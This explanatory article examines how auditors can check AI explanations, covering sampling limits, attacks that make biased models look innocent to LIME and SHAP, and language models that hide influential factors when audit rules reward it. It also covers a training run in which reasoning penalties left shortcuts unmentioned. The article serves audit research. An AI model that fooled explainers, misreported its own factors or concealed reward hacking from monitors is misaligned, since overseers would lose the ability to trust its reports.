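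CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut for AI standards. If the national members approve a draft at the comment stage, the standard can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If the transparency standard takes this route, a member that wants to add a requirement, such as a faithfulness test, may have to wait for that next version.

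## Can an auditor verify that an explanation is true?

An auditor can often verify that an explanation matches what an AI system does in a limited range of cases, but can rarely verify that it gives the real reason for a decision. The task is hardest for an auditor who sees only decisions and their explanations, and who may need more cases than there are people on Earth if the model is complex. Verification is easier when the auditor has access to the model or the model is simpler. But a provider that wants to mislead has several ways to make a biased system look unbiased.

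### An explanation as a region and a rule

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many decisions an outsider would have to collect to judge a provider's explanations. They treat a local explanation as a region of similar cases and a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions throughout it. Anchors, the method that looks for short conditions, fits this description exactly. LIME and gradient-based saliency maps fit it roughly, with a small neighbourhood as the region and a linear formula as the rule.

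In the invented loan program, an applicant needs at least 40 points from income and savings combined. Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that the program rejects everyone with less than €5,000 in savings. The region then contains all applicants below that amount, and the rule is "reject". The rule is wrong for those who earn €4,000 or more, because they reach 40 points without a bonus. If they make up 15% of the applicants in the region, the explanation has a local loss of 15%.

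In symbols, let *f* be the model, *Rₓ* the region given to applicant *x*, and *gₓ* the rule. The local loss is the probability that the rule and the model disagree about a random applicant *x*′ from the region:

*L*(*x*) = P(*gₓ*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′), given that *x*′ is in *Rₓ*)

The auditor sets a limit γ, for example 10%, and counts an explanation as bad if its local loss reaches this limit. The auditor then aims to estimate the share of applicants who received a bad explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this share to the average loss because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can produce the same average.

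The size of the regions matters too. A rule is always right but useless if its region contains only the applicant, and it has to replace the whole program if the region contains everybody. The locality, λ, is the share of all applicants in the smallest region.

The auditor in this theory receives a random sample of *n* applicants, with the decision and the explanation for each. A consumer group that collected letters from a bank's customers would be in a similar position. It could compare the letters, but it could not query the program about other applicants.

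### Why small regions defeat the auditor

To check one applicant's explanation, the auditor needs other applicants from the same region. If the region contains 10% of all applicants, a sample of 1,000 includes about 100 of them, and a rule with a local loss of 15% will be wrong for about 15 of them. If the region contains one applicant in a million, the sample will almost certainly include nobody else from it, so the auditor can only compare the explanation with the one decision it already fits.

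Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that combining weak evidence from many regions can also fail. They construct two kinds of model that come with identical explanations. With a tolerance of one percentage point, about 50% of the explanations are bad for one kind and about 54% for the other. They arrange the errors so that any group of fewer than 24 cases from the same region is equally likely under both. An auditor who has fewer than 24 cases in every region therefore can't tell which kind of model produced them.

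The proof in the appendix turns this into a number. Let ε be the larger of the auditor's two tolerances, one for the share of bad explanations and one for the limit γ. Whatever method the auditor uses, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least one time in three if

*n* ≤ 1/(2592 · λ^(1 − 8ε))

The preprint and the published NeurIPS version have the same constants. For small ε, the number of cases that may not be enough grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, so regions a tenth of the size require nearly ten times as many.

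There is also an upper bound, which shows when an audit can succeed. The auditor divides the cases into two groups and uses the decisions in the second group to check the explanations in the first. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of cases needed is at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the tolerance for the limit and ε₂ the tolerance for the share. This also grows with 1/λ, so large regions make an audit feasible.

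How small the regions are depends on the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which all cases lie on three nested spheres. The model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer spheres. A linear rule can't follow the curve of the spheres, so it is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in a large region. For a case on the outer sphere, a region small enough to avoid this contains at most a fraction 3^(1 − *d*) of all cases, where *d* is the number of features.

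With 20 features and ε = 0.01, λ is 3^(−19), or about one case in 1.2 billion. The bound is then

3^(19 × 0.92)/2592 ≈ 84,000

An auditor with 84,000 decisions may still have too few. With 50 features, the bound is about 10^18, more than 100 million times the world's population.

These figures are illustrative, because they combine two theorems about different kinds of explanation. The bound on *n* assumes box-shaped regions with a constant answer, as in Anchors, while the value of λ assumes round regions with a linear rule. The numbers are also on the low side, because the theorem in the main text has an extra ε in the denominator, which would make both of them 100 times larger.

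Distinguishing 50% from 54% is demanding, and many auditors would be satisfied with catching the provider in a single contradiction. This takes at least two applicants from the same region, since a careful provider will always make the rule fit the applicant who receives it. Among *n* applicants there are about *n*²/2 pairs. If the regions divide the population into equal groups, each pair shares a region with probability λ, so the auditor can expect one such pair when *n* is about √(2/λ). That is roughly 48,000 applicants with 20 features and 700 billion with 50, so even this easier test is impractical for a complex model.

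### What the theorem leaves open

The result applies to auditors who receive random cases. An auditor with black-box access can also invent applicants inside the region and submit them to the program, so the size of the region hardly matters. The test of an explanation card with 300 fictitious loan applicants works this way. But the invented applicants must be realistic, and the provider must not be able to recognise them as fictitious.

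Explanations are easier to audit for simple tables of data, even when the auditor has only random cases. Anchors is designed to make its regions as large as possible, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors explanations can be auditable when there are few features. A bank that uses five features, including income and savings, will have many applicants in each region. For images, Anchors pastes parts of the photograph onto other pictures. The results look nothing like real photographs, so almost no real image falls inside the region.

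The theorem doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP defines neither a region nor a rule that an auditor could compare with other decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave open how far an outsider can audit SHAP. A provider therefore can't cite the theorem as evidence that SHAP is easier to check.

Even a local loss of zero would not show that an explanation is true. Suppose a hiring program rejects all women, and every applicant with a career break happens to be a woman. The explanation "the program rejects people with a career break" then has a local loss of zero, although the program never uses career breaks. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard a low loss as necessary for trust but not sufficient.

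They conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations in this way, and that the only alternative is a third-party auditor with more access to the model. Their case is strong for images and other data with many features, but it goes too far for a short loan application, as their own remarks about Anchors suggest. They also don't establish what kind of access would be enough.

### How a biased model can look innocent

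The provider usually controls both the model and the tool that explains it, so a dishonest provider could manipulate the explanation. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019) describes changes to photographs that were too small for people to see and barely affected the model's output, but completely changed the saliency map. In one case, the map spelled out a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

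In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) attacked the two most popular explanation methods. Both methods feed the model artificial variations of a case. These often look odd, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, because the methods change each feature without regard to the others. The researchers trained a detector to recognise the artificial cases, then built a model that applied a biased rule to real people and a harmless rule to the artificial cases.

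In one experiment, researchers built a program that predicted reoffending from race alone when it received a real case, but used an irrelevant feature they had added to the data when it received an artificial one. The explanation method LIME tests a program mostly on artificial cases, so it attributed the predictions to the irrelevant feature. The attack worked less well against SHAP, another explanation method, but often hid the importance of race there too. Volkswagen's cars similarly detected emissions tests and turned on their full emissions controls only during them.

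One defence is to make the artificial cases harder to recognise. *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) does this by generating variations that follow the patterns in the real data. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) instead looks for signs that a model treats artificial cases differently from similar real ones. Both defences make this attack harder, but a provider with a better detector might still succeed.

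A provider can also mislead people without touching the model, by choosing whom SHAP compares them with. In the loan example, savings accounted for 25 of the 40 points that separated the rejected applicant from a typical one. Now suppose the provider picks a comparison applicant who earns €3,000 but has only €2,000 in savings and therefore gets 30 points, ten more than the rejected applicant. Income then accounts for the whole difference and savings for none:

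| Comparison applicant | Effect of income | Effect of savings |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 income, €10,000 savings | −15 | −25 |
| €3,000 income, €2,000 savings | −10 | 0 |

Every number in the second row is correct, but the explanation no longer shows the savings rule. *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge et al., 2023) showed that a provider can select a comparison group of real people in a way that a statistical check of the group does not detect. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the comparison group and running SHAP on it themselves, which requires access to the data and the program.

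Manipulation also limits what an auditor can learn from invented applications. A program that can detect LIME's artificial cases may also detect the auditor's. An auditor should therefore mix invented applications with real ones, or change only one fact in a real application.

Sometimes the auditor can test the system without relying on the provider's explanation. If a saliency map suggests that the entrance camera uses employees' eyes and noses to recognise them, the auditor can ask the same employees to walk past with different glasses. If the camera stops recognising them, it depends on their glasses, whatever the map shows. The auditor can settle one question that matters to the buyer this way, but only if someone thinks to test the effect of glasses.

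### Checking a language model's own account

A language model can explain its decisions in words, without a separate tool. A company could ask its hiring program to rate how much each fact about a candidate mattered, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (decisive). *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how an auditor should check such ratings.

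An auditor can replace one factor at a time and count how often the model's answer changes. In one example, a manager chooses between two candidates, and the model expects the manager to choose the first. Changing that candidate's race and gender doesn't alter the answer, so these facts have an influence of 0. Removing the requirement to be punctual reverses the answer, so that requirement has an influence of 1. A truthful report would contain these two numbers.

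Every replacement requires a run of the model, so an auditor with a limited budget can't check every factor thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues prove that focusing the checks on the factors that the model rates as important creates an incentive to hide important factors.

Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time, and the auditor tests it with three replacements. The measured influence can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but never 0.5. If the penalty is the squared difference between the report and the measurement, a truthful report of 0.5 receives an average penalty of (0.5 × 0.5)/3, or about 0.083. A report of 0 receives no penalty, because the auditor then never checks the factor.

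Now suppose the auditor checks each factor with a probability of 40%, whatever the model reports. The expected penalty for a truthful report is 0.4 × 0.083, or about 0.03. For a report of 0, it is 0.4 × (0.25 + 0.083), or about 0.13, so truthful reporting gives the model the lower penalty.

Rewarding the model for every factor it reports doesn't solve the problem, because this gives the model an incentive to exaggerate factors that had no influence. Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report and spending the rest on the factors the model rates highly.

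They first tested these rules on a simulated agent that always maximised its score, using measurements from 4,000 cases:

| How the auditor chooses what to check | Result for the simulated agent |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the reported importance | It hid 36.9% of the factors |
| The same, with a reward for reporting factors | It exaggerated factors that had no influence |
| Independently of the report | It reported all factors truthfully |
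| 10% independently, the rest by reported importance | It reported about 98% truthfully |

Devoting 10% of the budget to independent checks is not always enough. Suppose five factors each change the answer half the time, and the auditor can make two checks with three replacements each. A fully truthful report receives a penalty of 2 × 0.083, or about 0.17. A report of 0 for every factor faces only the independent checks, so its penalty is 0.67 multiplied by their share of the budget. Hiding every factor therefore brings a smaller penalty than truthful reporting unless that share exceeds 25%. The 10% share worked in almost all of the measured cases because many factors there either decided the answer or had no effect, and measurements of such factors contain no random error.

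Zhang and colleagues then tested five commercial models, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from DeepSeek. Each model had to choose between a truthful report, one that hid everything, and several others. When the researchers listed the expected reward for each option, the models overwhelmingly hid the factors under report-based checks and told the truth under independent ones. When given only a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less. The danger today therefore comes mainly from models trained or instructed to maximise an audit score. But over repeated rounds with feedback, the models began to hide more under report-based checks.

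The ratings also contained errors when nobody had given the models a reason to hide anything. In questions about social bias, the models often understated the influence of facts such as race, gender and age, which an auditor of a hiring program would most want to know about. A correct answer was only a weak sign of a truthful report. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between reports and measurements averaged 0.965 for arithmetic problems but 0.458 for questions that required implicit reasoning.

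The measurements can also miss factors that matter because the auditor changes only one at a time. Suppose a hiring program rejects anyone who has no driving licence or lives abroad. If a candidate has no licence and lives abroad, correcting either fact alone still leads to rejection, so the auditor would conclude that neither mattered. Testing all combinations would show that both did, but ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations.

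An auditor checking any explanation, including a bank's letter, should choose some of the factors to test before reading it. If the letter mentions only income, an auditor who tests only income will never discover the bank's rule about savings.

### Written reasoning

The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer can leave out factors that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the method is still useful to auditors because they only need to be able to question the model and read its answers and written reasoning.

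Training can make the omissions worse. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task properly, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the automatic grading. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

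Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26% more, or 1,260, at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 112 to about 459. An auditor who counted only suspicious words in the reasoning would have reported a large improvement.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any product. In a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The provider's training records therefore matter to an auditor, because clean reasoning is weaker evidence if the provider trained the model to produce it.

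Written reasoning can still be informative. Zhang and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which models' explanations of themselves helped predict their behaviour. An auditor can use the reasoning to find things that may be worth testing, but it needs support from other evidence.

### What access to the model adds

With white-box access, an auditor can run the explanation tool on the model, choose the settings and the comparison group, and check whether the result matches the explanation the provider sent to the applicant. This removes several opportunities for manipulation, but it doesn't prove that the tool itself is faithful to the model.

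One way to test a saliency tool is to erase what the model has learned and check whether the maps change. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this by replacing the parameters of image models with random numbers. Some methods still drew very similar maps, which followed the outlines in the picture. If a map of a face still highlights the eyes and nose after the entrance camera's software has lost all its training, the original map was not evidence that the software uses those features. The test takes little time, and an auditor could require it for every saliency map, but a map that passes may still be wrong in other ways.

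Researchers can also trace how a language model computes an answer and compare this with the model's own explanation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. The answer was right, but nobody could have established from the text alone that the explanation was false.

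But such tracing is not yet an audit method. It gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. The researchers traced a simplified copy of the model, so they had to check that the original behaved the same way. An auditor could use tracing to refute a particular explanation, but could hardly use it to confirm the explanations in thousands of rejection letters.

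### Models that people can read

A provider can build a model that needs no separate explanation instead of explaining a complex one. The loan program is a short table of points, so an auditor can read it, calculate any applicant's score and see why the bank rejected someone. The auditor can then easily expose a manipulated explanation, if they can confirm that the bank uses this table.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). One of its examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted reoffending about as accurately as the commercial program COMPAS. When the data is a table of meaningful facts, a provider should therefore have to show that a complex model is clearly better before using one. The argument is weaker for face recognition and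 programs that read CVs, because nobody has found a short list of rules that does these jobs well.

People can also miss mistakes in a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a serious mistake. The researchers suspect that the additional information overwhelmed them. An auditor has more time to examine a model than a loan officer using it, so this is a bigger problem for human oversight than for audits.

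Some questions about a model are hard to answer even when the model is simple. For example, an auditor may want to find a small set of features that determines the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves, under a standard assumption of computer science, that for linear models, finding a set that works for all cases is harder than finding one that works for a single case. For decision trees and neural networks, finding a set for a single case is harder. An auditor therefore can't tell which questions can be answered just from a provider's statement that its model is "interpretable".

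### What a proof can establish

Mathematical proof avoids the sampling problem. Suppose the bank's letter states that the program rejects everyone who earns less than €4,000 and has less than €5,000 in savings. An auditor who knows the table of points can prove this. Income below €4,000 gives fewer than 40 points, and savings below €5,000 give no bonus, so the total is always below 40. The proof covers every possible applicant in that region, even if only one person in a billion falls within it.

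Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg mention methods that explain neural networks with this kind of certainty, and they regard their own result as a reason to develop such methods. The main obstacle is that exact proofs are not yet feasible for networks as large as the entrance camera's. A proof also has to cover impossible inputs unless somebody defines which inputs are possible, so it may fail because of a face that no person could have.

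Cryptography offers a different kind of proof, which an applicant can check without seeing the provider's model. For *ExpProof*, Yadav and colleagues (2025) had the provider commit to a model, which fixes the model without revealing it. With each explanation, the provider then sends a mathematical proof that it ran LIME correctly on that model. This would prevent a provider from inventing explanations or quietly explaining a different model. But the proof doesn't show that the explanation is accurate, because LIME can give a misleading answer even when it is run correctly.

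Neither kind of proof can establish a cause outside the model. An auditor has to examine the bank's records and talk to its staff to find out whether a loan officer also relied on an inconsistent payslip, or looked for a reason only after deciding.

### What an auditor could certify

An auditor who certifies "explainability" without defining it lets readers assume the strongest meaning. It would be more honest to certify a specific claim for a stated system version and range of cases. The claims below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to verify.

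| Claim | How an auditor can check it | Support available |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation is supplied with each decision | Inspect a random sample of decisions | Strong |
| The stated tool produced the explanation from the model in use | Rerun the tool on a copy whose fingerprint matches, or verify a cryptographic proof | Strong with access to the model. Cryptographic proofs are still rare |
| Similar cases get similar explanations | Repeat the explanation for slightly changed cases | Strong for the cases and changes tested |
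| The simple rule predicts the decisions in its region | Compare it with other decisions, submit invented cases, or prove it | Good for simple tables and small models. Very weak for images if the auditor sees only decisions and explanations |
| The factors in the explanation affected the decision | Change them and see whether the decision changes | Good for single factors, if the system can't recognise the test |
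| The explanation leaves out no important factor | Test factors chosen independently of the explanation, and inspect the model | Partial, because factors can work in combination and nobody may think of the right one |
| The model's written reasoning shows how it reached the answer | Add hints, check the training records, and trace the computation | Weak. Tests can refute the claim more easily than confirm it |
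| The explanation gives the real cause of the decision | Read the whole model and examine what people did with its output | Good only for models that people can read in full. No general method exists for large neural networks |
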